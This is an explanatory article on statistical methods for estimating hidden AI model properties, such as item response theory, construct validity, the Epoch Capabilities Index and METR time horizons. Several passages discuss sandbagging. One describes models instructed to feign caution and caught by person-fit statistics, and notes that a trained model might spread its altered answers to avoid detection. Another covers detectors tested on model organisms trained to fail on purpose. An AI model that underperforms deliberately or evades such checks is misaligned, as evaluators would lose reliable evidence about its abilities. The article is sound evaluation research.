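# Estimating hidden AI capabilities without a theory of how models think

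## What is a narrow estimator of a hidden model property?

AI evaluation is the practice of testing an AI system to find out what it can do and how it is likely to behave. Most of these systems are large language models, neural networks that developers train on large amounts of text and that can answer questions, write software or carry out longer tasks. Developers, government institutes and independent testers use the results to compare models and to decide whether a model is safe to release. Much of what they want to know concerns hidden properties, which are features of a model that nobody can observe directly and that evaluators have to infer. Examples include how capable a model is in chemistry, whether it is holding back during a test (sandbagging), and whether it has recognized that it is being tested rather than put to real use (evaluation awareness).

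An estimator is a rule that turns observations into a value for a hidden property of a model. Evaluators build one when they need a number, even though researchers have no agreed account of how AI models represent the world and reason about it. They judge the estimator by how well its values fit the model's behaviour. A narrow estimator covers one property, one purpose and a limited range of models, and its users drop it when it stops working.

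### Performance, capability and propensity

Suppose a model answers 124 of 200 physics questions correctly, a score of 62%, and an evaluator wants to know what it could do elsewhere. Even within physics, the score is ambiguous. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is the model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions that make up the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions.

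The choice changes the error bars. If the 200 questions are a random sample from a larger population, the usual formula puts generalized accuracy between about 55% and 69%, with 95% confidence. If only these 200 questions matter, the only uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency from one attempt to the next. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes.

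Evaluators usually want to know more than how a model would do on further physics questions. They may want to know whether it could help an engineer design a pump, and whether it would actually help or would bluff when it reached the edge of its knowledge. Performance is what the model did on this test, while capability is what it can do under suitable conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This makes a capability a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, since the prompt may have been confusing or the model may have been sandbagging. Evaluators try to close the gap between performance and capability by elicitation, which means prompting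 or training the model to show its full ability.

Propensity is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way when the situation invites it. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that more capability never reduces a model's success, but too much or too little of a propensity can. They give the example of a model that likes red and must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make the model choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, it takes a much stronger preference. The arithmetic is trivial in both cases, so an error is evidence about the preference. The researchers also wrote easy questions for their experiments, so that a lack of ability wouldn't mask a propensity. On the physics test, by contrast, some of the missing 38 points may come from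 ignorance of physics and some from a habit of guessing or refusing, and the total score alone doesn't show how many come from each.

### The four parts of an estimator

To infer anything else from the 62%, an evaluator needs a target, a set of observations, an assumed link between them, and a check.

The target is the hidden property, along with a statement of what a higher value would mean. Evaluators often fail to define it. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, roughly 22% of which did not define what they measure.

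Most evaluations produce a table with a row for each system, a column for each question and a result in each cell. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Data* calls this the response matrix and warns that evaluators must decide what each row represents. When a model works through a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it recover from errors, the row describes the model and scaffold together, and so does any ability inferred from it. Empty cells can also mislead evaluators. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, older models had attempted only the earlier problems, so the empty cells cluster among the weaker systems.

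Some test questions also contain mistakes. About 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a widely used set of mathematics problems, are faulty; one answer key accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". Truong and colleagues report that when the faulty items were removed, the same DeepSeek-R1 model moved from ninth to second place among eleven models.

The link is the assumption about how the hidden property produces the observations, and it is the part that evaluators most often leave unstated. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that every reported score already contains one. The commonest comes from classical test theory, the oldest statistical model of human testing:

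φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ is the true score and ε is an error that averages to zero. Under this assumption, the evaluator can report the average score. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, gives a different answer from the same data. Jo and Wilson applied both methods to seven open models and eight tasks. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks, but its ability estimate was higher on one because that task's questions were harder.

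Language models also strain the assumption of random error. Rewording a question can shift their performance systematically, so Jo and Wilson add a term for the wording:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

For question *i*, s(xᵢ) is the shift caused by the phrasing xᵢ. A benchmark normally contains one phrasing per question, so an evaluator can't tell whether a model did badly because it is weak on the question or because of the phrasing. Testing several phrasings helps, but the evaluator still has to assume that they resemble the ones people would naturally use.

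The check tests whether the values are any good. Since the true value is hidden, evaluators usually compare the estimator with behaviour. The basic form is held-out prediction, in which they build the estimator without some of the behaviour and see whether it predicts what they left out. In a response matrix, they can blank out some cells and predict them from the rest. A more demanding version uses estimates from one test to predict behaviour on another. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report that propensities they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and that propensities and capabilities together predicted better than either did alone.

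### Narrow and temporary

Three further decisions turn the physics score into a narrow estimator. First, the evaluator fixes a purpose, such as deciding which new models need a longer examination by experts. The purpose determines how much error is tolerable. A screening tool that sends a few harmless models to the experts takes up some of their time, but the same error rate might be unacceptable in a tool that clears models for release. Second, she states the range the estimator covers, here text-only undergraduate physics for current models on one scaffold. Third, she writes down a condition for dropping the estimator, for example that its predictions on fresh questions miss by more than ten points for two models in a row. Writing the condition down beforehand makes it harder to explain away the misses later.

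A general account of how a model represents and reasons would explain much more than a narrow estimator does. It would describe how the network stores what it has learned about pressure and flow and how it combines those pieces to solve a problem, and the same description would yield predictions for the exam, the pump and the reworded question. It would also show in advance where an estimator would fail. Users of a narrow estimator mostly learn this from its wrong predictions, a drawback that researchers who practise what they call pragmatic interpretability accept in exchange for tools that work now.

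Jo and Wilson demand that evaluations rest on a "theory of capability", which means that evaluators should state what a score stands for and how answers depend on it. This is much more modest than demanding a general account of how models think, and they hold that no one theory of capability is strictly better than the rest. They also consider the objection that a benchmark is an engineer's rule of thumb, useful so long as it tracks what developers care about. They reply that even a rule of thumb depends on a decision about which variation to ignore. That seems right, and stating the theory takes the engineer very little work. A sentence or two about the link between the capability and the answers is enough to show a later user where the score stops applying.

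### Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs

Psychologists faced the same difficulty long before language models existed. By the 1940s, learning theorists were explaining rats' behaviour with unobserved quantities such as "drive" and "habit strength", and they disagreed about what using these terms committed them to claiming. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) proposed a distinction that still applies.

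MacCorquodale and Meehl use electrical resistance as an example of an intervening variable, which only summarises observations. Stating a wire's resistance just states what current will flow at a given voltage. Every word in the statement reduces to measurements, and the value comes from grouping terms in the measured relation, so if that relation holds, the statement can't be wrong in any other way. A hypothetical construct also has what they call "surplus meaning", which goes beyond the observations. When physicists speak of electrons, they mean that something exists, and no list of meter readings fully captures that claim. This is why a physicist can derive the law that pressure times volume is constant at a fixed temperature from the hypothesis that gases consist of small moving particles, but can't derive the hypothesis from the law.

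Using an intervening variable such as habit strength commits a researcher to very little. The psychologist Clark Hull defined habit strength as a function of four measurable quantities, including the number of rewards and the delay before each. MacCorquodale and Meehl counted 15 equivalent ways to group the terms of such an equation into intervening variables, and researchers can choose among them only for convenience. If a researcher also claims that habit strength is a state of the animal's nerves, that claim could be false even if the equation fits every rat's behavior.

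They were most worried about shifting from one use to the other without notice. A writer may introduce "libido" as a harmless label for a set of sexual needs. Some pages later the writer says it flows, gets dammed up and turns into anxiety, and is explaining behaviour with properties that nobody ever argued for. An evaluator can do the same by using "ability 1.3" to summarise which questions a model tends to answer correctly, then saying that the model failed because it was hiding its knowledge. That second claim is about something inside the model, and needs evidence beyond the ability score.

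A narrow estimator can begin as an intervening variable, but evaluators still need to know whether it measures what its name suggests. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) took up that question in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, after a committee of the American Psychological Association had tried to specify what research should be done before a test is published. Some tests can be checked against an outside standard, such as later success in a job, but a test of anxiety has no such standard that anyone fully trusts. For such cases, the committee introduced the term construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the property it is said to capture.

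Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. This correlation can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation, but it is weak evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety, since X might measure academic ambition instead. Ambition looks like a poor explanation once we learn that X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with vocational aims. The evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety comes from the whole pattern, including the absence of some correlations, and diverse predictions add more support than similar ones.

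In *On construct validity*, a review written fifty years later, Smith credits Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 paper with the view that validating a measure of an inferred entity involves basic theory testing. But Cronbach and Meehl also allow that little or no theory in the usual sense may be needed early in the life of a construct, or when the aim is thoroughly practical. The claim may only be that certain behaviours go together and that untested members of the group will behave like the rest. Even this claim can be tested, because it could turn out to be false.

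Their best example is the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch, and they came to trust mercury partly because it agreed with touch. Mercury then proved more regular than touch, since samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. The theory of moving molecules explained the agreement, and touch, the original standard, dropped to a minor role. This is encouraging for evaluators because an instrument can become useful before anyone can explain why it works. But mercury could be tested against stable melting points, while developers replace their models every few months.

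### Checks and sources of evidence

When there is no known reference, such as a melting point, to check an estimator against, one way to check it is to see whether it agrees with an independent measure. MacCorquodale and Meehl observe that an electric current can be measured by the silver it deposits or by the deflection of a needle. No definition guarantees that the two will match, so a match is an empirical discovery. Two estimators that use the same questions in the same wording support each other much less, because one flaw can produce both results.

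A detector sorts cases into those with a property and those without it. Evaluators often report its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random case with the property above a random case without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If a sandbagging detector reaches 0.9, then in nine out of ten pairs of one sandbagged and one honest answer, the sandbagged answer gets the higher score. Computing the AUROC requires knowing which answers were sandbagged, so researchers make model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known property, such as failing chemistry questions on purpose. A detector that works on these models may not work on a model that developed the property on its own.

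All these estimators use evidence from outputs, activations and interventions. Outputs are a model's answers, written reasoning and actions. They are the easiest evidence to collect and don't require access to the model's internals, but a sandbagging model produces misleading outputs.

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes a text. A researcher can use them to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects one property from those numbers. The probe provides evidence beyond the model's answer, but it may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the property, such as the style of the test questions.

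In an intervention, the evaluator changes something and observes the effect. She can alter the instructions, train the model further, or use steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations or removing it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a simple version in which instructions push a model to different points on a scale from −3 to +3, and the evaluator estimates the propensity from its answers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used the same approach on six families of models and could measure how far the propensity had shifted.

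An estimate may change as intended when an evaluator modifies a model, yet still measure the wrong property. Cronbach and Meehl discuss coaching pupils for an intelligence test. A rise in scores is evidence for the test if the coaching also improves the pupils' schoolwork, but evidence against it if the coaching improves only their test-taking. An evaluator who has deliberately changed a model's score therefore also has to look at its behaviour outside the test.

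## How is an ability estimated from scores alone?

Item response theory places the ability of models and the difficulty of questions on one scale, so it can distinguish a score of 62% on an easy test from the same score on a hard one. Psychologists developed it for human exams. Evaluators now use it to compare AI models that took different tests, shorten expensive benchmarks and notice when a model's answers are inconsistent with each other.

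### The two-parameter model

A widely used version describes each question with two numbers:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P(correct) is the probability that a particular model answers a particular question correctly. The model's ability is θ (theta), which is the same for every question, and the question's difficulty is b. When θ equals b, the formula gives one half, so a question's difficulty is the ability at which a model has an even chance of answering it correctly.

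The remaining term, a, is the question's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the question's difficulty. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a is 1 and 88% of the time if a is 2. If a is only 0.2, it succeeds 55% of the time, and its answer gives almost no information about its ability. An ambiguous question or a faulty answer key can make a this low.

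Suppose a model answers three questions, all with a = 1, whose difficulties are −1, 0 and 1. It gets the easy and middle questions right and the hard one wrong. The evaluator looks for the ability θ that makes this pattern most probable. The pattern has a probability of 0.27 at θ = 0 and 0.23 at θ = 2, with a peak of 0.33 at θ ≈ 0.80. At that peak, the model's chances of answering the three questions correctly are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, which add up to two, the number it got right.

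Those probabilities are close together, a sign that three answers don't determine the ability precisely. The uncertainty depends on each question's information, a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. Here the three values are 0.12, 0.21 and 0.25, which add up to 0.58. The standard error is one divided by the square root of that total, about 1.3, so a 95% interval runs from roughly −1.8 to 3.4. A model at the bottom of that range would get the middle question right 15% of the time and a model at the top 97% of the time, so the interval is too wide to be useful.

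More questions reduce the standard error, though slowly. With ten questions at each difficulty and the same two-thirds success rate, the estimate stays at 0.80 and the standard error falls to 0.41. With a hundred at each difficulty, it falls to 0.13. Better questions achieve the same precision with fewer of them. A question is most informative when its difficulty matches the model's ability, and its information grows with the square of its discrimination. So 25 well-matched questions with a = 2 give the same standard error, 0.20, as 100 well-matched questions with a = 1. A question five units too easy gives less than a thirtieth as much information as a well-matched one.

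Jo and Wilson point out that two models with equal accuracy can receive different abilities if they miss questions of different discrimination. If the easy, middle and hard questions have discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2, a model that misses only the hard question gets an ability of 0.50, while a model that misses only the easy one gets 1.91. This difference is fair only if the hard question separates strong models from weak ones as sharply as a discrimination of 2 implies.

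So far we have treated the questions' properties as known. In practice, evaluators have to estimate them from the answers of many models, which is called calibration. They can then test a new model adaptively. After each answer, they update their estimate of the model's ability, then ask the question that is most informative for that estimate.

Calibration does not fix the scale's zero or its unit. If an evaluator adds 5 to every ability and every difficulty, no prediction changes, so a θ of 0.80 means nothing without a reference point. A common solution is to assume in advance that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This also prevents a model with a perfect score from receiving an infinite ability. But the assumption changes the results. In the three-question example, it lowers the estimate from 0.80 to 0.30 and the standard error from 1.3 to 0.78. The extra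 precision comes from assuming that the new model resembles the others, since the model has answered no further questions.

### Shorter tests and altered models

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest application of these methods to AI safety tests. The researchers collected answers from 192 language models to 5,255 questions on eight safety benchmarks. A "correct" answer is the one the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request, answering a harmless request that only looks harmful, or telling the truth. The "ability" they estimate is therefore often closer to a propensity.

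The researchers wanted to know how many distinct properties the eight benchmarks measure. For each of 134 models with complete data, they estimated one ability per benchmark, then looked for factors, hidden quantities that would explain why some of the abilities rise and fall together. One factor accounted for 47% of the variation, two for 69% and three for 77%. They chose three and named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Some of their statistical criteria favoured two factors, so the evidence for three is weaker than the evidence against one, and they treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

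Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. A model that starts refusing indiscriminately scores higher on the first two benchmarks and lower on the third, and a plain average hides this change. When the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging the three, the ranking of unseen models from a 25-question test correlated with the ranking from the full average at 0.96 instead of 0.79.

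To find out how much a benchmark can be shortened, the researchers calibrated the questions on three quarters of the models and predicted the full scores of the rest, repeating this for 20 random splits. About ten adaptively chosen questions, or 1 to 3% of a benchmark, predicted scores on three of the benchmarks with 18 to 34% less error than ten random questions did. With 50 questions, however, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks, so careful selection may not be worth the calibration for an evaluator who can ask that many. The researchers also note that predicting a model's benchmark score doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

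The fitted formula also assigns a probability to each pattern of answers, which evaluators can use to look for manipulation. In the first three-question example, a model that misses only the easy question gets the same ability estimate, 0.80, as the model that misses only the hard one, but the first pattern has a probability of 0.04 and the second 0.33. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a whole set of answers is under the formula.

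Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the idea by telling models to be as cautious as possible because they were being evaluated. They call this sandbagging, although it makes a model look safer than it is rather than less able. Some models received the instruction for every question, and others only for their weakest category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. With the cut-off set to wrongly flag 10% of unaltered models, person-fit caught 57 of the 61 runs with selective caution but only 11 of the 31 with uniform caution, which looks much like the ordinary behaviour of a cautious model.

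An earlier estimate of the same model's ability helps with those cases. Comparing it with the result of a new 40-question test caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs, and the two methods together caught 94 to 97% of runs of each kind. An evaluator testing a model for the first time has no earlier estimate, so they can expect only the lower detection rate of person-fit. All of these models were following a simple instruction. The researchers did not test a model trained to evade such checks, which could spread out its altered answers to look natural.

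Changes of model are easier to detect. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can replace the model without changing its name. Forty questions were enough to tell apart 99.5% of the 8,911 possible pairs of models on at least one benchmark. The researchers also queried 16 services again and, by comparing 500 answers from each with stored ones, correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models behind them. One service's results changed on a third of the TruthfulQA questions in two months, whereas normal variation would have changed about 2%. To detect such a change, the evaluator needs only a record of the model's earlier answers, not an interpretation of the factors.

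### Few models, many questions

Human exams may have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen questions, while AI evaluations have many questions and relatively few models. The models are also not independent of one another. In the safety study, 36 of the 192 models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

With so few test-takers, a question can look better than it is. If all the stronger models happen to get it right and all the weaker ones get it wrong, its best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this problem by splitting their models into two halves. On AdvBench, the 25 questions that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding prior assumptions that discourage extreme values raised this to 68%, so about a third of these questions' apparent discrimination still came from chance.

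*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examined such failures with simulations, where the true abilities are known. The study based its simulated questions and abilities on six widely used benchmarks and compared four estimation tools under 18,000 conditions. The tools included marginal maximum likelihood, the standard method that the safety study used, and a neural-network estimator of the type proposed in *Lost in Benchmarks?*. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle the size gave unreliable rankings and estimates of question properties when the set of models was small or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. Both situations are common in AI, where models often cluster by family and generation.

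One approach is to get more information from each answer. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) replaces right-or-wrong scores with probabilities, such as the probability a model gives to the correct option or its success rate over many attempts. In simulations, this method calibrated questions reliably with as few as two test-takers, 30 to 60 times fewer than the usual method needed. But the simulated conditions were favorable, because the abilities came from a bell curve and the noise added to each probability had a standard deviation of only 0.01. The researchers' tests on real models are better evidence. Across 6,612 saved training versions of language models and ten benchmarks, 50 questions per benchmark supported decisions at least as accurate as those from the traditional approach, once the questions had been calibrated on existing answers.

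Even with a larger sample, the results would still depend on which models are in it. Calibration provides no information about a question that every model passes or every model fails, so evaluators usually delete it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped 188 questions because they had no usable answers or no variation. Deleting such questions is reasonable for comparing existing models. But a question that every model fails today may reveal a new ability in next year's model, and a test shortened to suit current models will no longer contain it.

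### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks themselves go out of date quickly. Early language models all score zero on the hardest current tests and current models score near 100% on the early ones, so no single benchmark covers the whole period. The research organisation Epoch AI joins many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks:

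score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, defined as the capability at which a model scores 50%. The slope α depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A benchmark whose tasks are similarly difficult has a steep slope, because a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most tasks to solving most of them.

For example, suppose all slopes are 1 and an older model scores 73% on benchmark A and 12% on benchmark B. Its ability is one unit above A's difficulty and two units below B's, so B is three units harder than A. A newer model has only taken B, and scores 50%. This puts it two units above the older model, so the formula predicts it would score 95% on A. Ho and colleagues solve the same problem for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores. Those scores cover less than a fifth of the possible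 model-benchmark pairs, so the result depends on having enough models that link one benchmark to another. The researchers leave out models with three or fewer scores.

On the original paper's scale, the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense language understanding, is fixed at zero. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published index stretches and shifts these numbers so that, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. If that is the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one unit on the original scale equals about 24 index points. That puts GPT-4 at about 125, about 25 points below GPT-5.

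In one check of the scale, Ho and colleagues compared the formula's scores with the real ones using R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect. R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The formula had been fitted to those same scores, so this mostly shows that a single number summarises them fairly well.

A better check used data from outside the index. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and kept the rest for validation. The R² was 0.85. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics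 problems, reached 0.97, higher than the index, but on only about ten models. The index therefore predicts a useful measure that it was not built from, although METR's tasks are also mostly about software and similar technical work.

Agreement with rival rankings is weaker evidence. *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI models, found that two of its estimated effects kept their direction when it replaced Epoch's index with one from the company Artificial Analysis. That is reassuring for the audit, but two indices can yield effects in the same direction and still rate particular models quite differently.

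The single number mispredicts some scores, and the errors can show where a model is unusually strong or weak. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests understanding of images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can write software should look at programming benchmarks as well as the index.

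The choice of benchmarks also affects the ability estimate. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty makes it count roughly twice, although no model has answered anything new. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and would prefer to work with individual questions, but many developers publish only totals. They also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly every model still scores close to zero on them, where the formula is almost flat.

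### Factor models and the size of the model

Researchers can also use the scores to estimate how many abilities there are, rather than summarizing ability as a single number. In a factor model, each benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus measurement error. If language models that do well on one logic test also do well on the others, the logic tests receive large weights on the same factor, which a researcher may call "reasoning". Burnell and colleagues (2023) and Ilić and Gignac (2024) brought this approach from the study of human intelligence to language models.

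Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) started from scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, training data and computing power. Their observational scaling laws first compress a table of benchmark scores into a few numbers per model, using principal component analysis to find the directions in which the models differ most. Within a family of models, these numbers rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. The researchers use them to predict performance on other tasks without training a new series of models for every prediction.

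Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that both approaches largely measure a model's size instead of a hidden ability. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so the main factor in a table of scores largely reflects the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a network), which the developer already knows. He adds that principal component analysis tries to explain all the variation in the scores, including the errors, which makes its results less reliable on new tasks.

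For comparison, if a researcher gives arithmetic, vocabulary and running tests to children between five and fifteen, the older ones will do better on all three. A factor model will find one strong general factor, which is mostly age. That factor predicts the scores well, but calling it "athletic intelligence" would be a mistake.

Kearns's structured capabilities model separates the two steps. Size influences a set of capabilities, and those capabilities produce the scores, with measurement error. He fitted all three approaches to open models' results on the subtasks of the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, taken from a public leaderboard. His model fitted better than the ordinary factor model after accounting for complexity, and it no longer had the dominant factor that tracked size. It also had lower errors on held-out subtasks than observational scaling laws. The held-out result is more important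 here because it shows that accounting for size improves prediction as well as interpretation.

An evaluator who only wants to predict a total score may not mind that the main factor follows model size, because size does predict totals. But the factor helps little in choosing between two models of the same size, and it is poor evidence that a model has a distinct ability to reason. The structured model is also hard to apply to leading commercial models, because it needs each model's size and their developers rarely publish it.

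Size also doesn't have the same effect in every family. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, criticise the method of Ruan and colleagues for using a separate coefficient for each pairing of a family with a benchmark, which they say leads to poor fit and weak prediction. Their alternative is

θ = α + βx

where θ is now a list of abilities, x contains the model's size and the amount of its training data, and β is the effect of those inputs. The term α is shared by all models in a family and represents how efficiently the family turns its inputs into ability. Two models of equal size can then differ because one developer used better data or methods. On 12 benchmarks, Cai and colleagues found that separate patterns for each skill described the results better than one overall law. The names of the skills are partly an input,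 however, since the researchers choose certain benchmarks in advance to represent a single skill each.

The Epoch index can't simply be a measure of scale either, although it also rises with the logarithm of training compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen about sixfold each year, with a range from no reduction to fiftyfold. If the sixfold estimate is even roughly right, a recent model scores well above an older one trained with the same compute.

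### Do equal steps mean equal gains?

Ho and colleagues report that the capability of the leading models has grown by about 0.55 units a year. Such a rate describes progress only if the scale does more than rank the models, because a step from 1 to 1.5 must represent the same gain as a step from 2 to 2.5.

Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook uses the general theory of measurement to set out when numbers can represent a quantity. Numbers represent order if the larger object always gets the larger number. They represent addition if the number for two joined objects is the sum of their separate numbers. Length meets both conditions, and the second can be checked by laying two rods end to end. Nobody knows how to join two language models so that their abilities add up. Scores can therefore support a claim about which model is more capable, but they can't establish by themselves how much more capable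 it is.

In item response theory, the size of a unit of ability, θ, comes from the assumed S-shaped curve. The effect of one more unit on the odds of a right answer depends on the question's discrimination, a. It multiplies the odds by 2.7 when a = 1 and by 7.4 when a = 2. A unit would therefore have a constant meaning in terms of right answers only if every question had the same discrimination, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discriminations within each safety benchmark varied by roughly a factor of ten.

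Someone could also stretch the ability scale at one end, bend the curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores. Ho and colleagues' conversion from capability C to a time horizon of exp(3.69C − 4.58) minutes is one such stretch.

| Model | Capability | Converted time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

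On the capability scale, the increase from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.62) is larger than the increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 (0.43). In minutes, the first increase (33) is much smaller than the second (144). The models are in the same order in both columns, but we can't tell from the scores alone which spacing is right.

The leading models' scores on the capability scale have risen at a fairly constant rate, and scores are roughly linear in the logarithms of compute and time horizon. Such simple relationships are a good reason to prefer one scale to another, and they make forecasting easier. But they don't show that equal increases in score bring equal gains in what a model can do for its users.

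The dispute affects a prominent finding by Ho and colleagues, that growth in estimated ability sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. Growth in METR's time horizons also appeared to speed up that year. But when the researchers ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration in 38% of cases on average. Benchmark developers were also testing more mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning just as models trained for such work appeared. The formula can allow for harder and steeper benchmarks, but only if every benchmark follows the same basic curve. If the newer ones don't, some of the apparent acceleration comes from the change in tests.

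An evaluator who uses the index to decide which models experts should examine first needs only the models' ranking, and the evidence for the ranking is fairly good. A claim that progress has doubled in speed needs more support, ideally from a scale whose difficulty values do not depend on the models being tested.

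## How is an ability estimated from the difficulty of tasks?

An evaluator can set the difficulty of each task before any model attempts it, then find the difficulty at which a given model starts to fail. A model's result then depends only on its own answers. Item response theory instead estimates difficulty from models' successes and failures, so every new model can shift the scale. To set difficulties without model results, researchers have used the time people need for a task, ratings of what it demands, and the length of the shortest rule that solves it.

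### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. The paper uses 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take people a few seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and the longest tasks take up to 30 hours.

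The first step is to time skilled people on the tasks. METR used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no timings and estimated the length themselves.

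The model then attempts each task about eight times, and the evaluators count each attempt as a success or a failure. How long the model takes plays no part. Next, they fit a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted for each model. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same shape as in item response theory, but it uses the logarithm of human time in place of a learned difficulty, and the slope varies by model instead of by question.

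Suppose the fit gives a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. The model then has a 65% chance of success on a one-hour task, which is one halving below the horizon, and a 35% chance on a four-hour task. The 80% horizon corresponds to odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 halvings, which makes the task about one-fifth as long, so the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

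A model with the same 50% horizon and a slope of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 46 minutes, so we can't tell from the 50% horizon alone how reliable a model is on shorter tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The same formula gives our model a 95% horizon of four minutes, but a few mislabelled tasks could change that figure greatly, and the researchers do not think they can measure such high success rates with confidence.

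A model with a 50% horizon of two hours tends to solve some two-hour tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, rather than having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's later data, which cover 26 models and 228 tasks. In 83% of model-task pairs, all the attempts had the same outcome. The fitted curves would imply about 60% if the attempts were independent.

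In the original study, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. Kwa and colleagues trust this trend more than any single horizon. If their tasks are easy for their length, every model's horizon will be too long, but the growth rate will be much the same. METR has since revised the estimates, and by 2026 the strongest models were becoming too capable for its tasks to measure well.

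### What human time has to measure

The method requires only that the model's success rate falls steadily as tasks get longer. It doesn't depend on whether the model solves a task as a person would, or on what happens inside the network.

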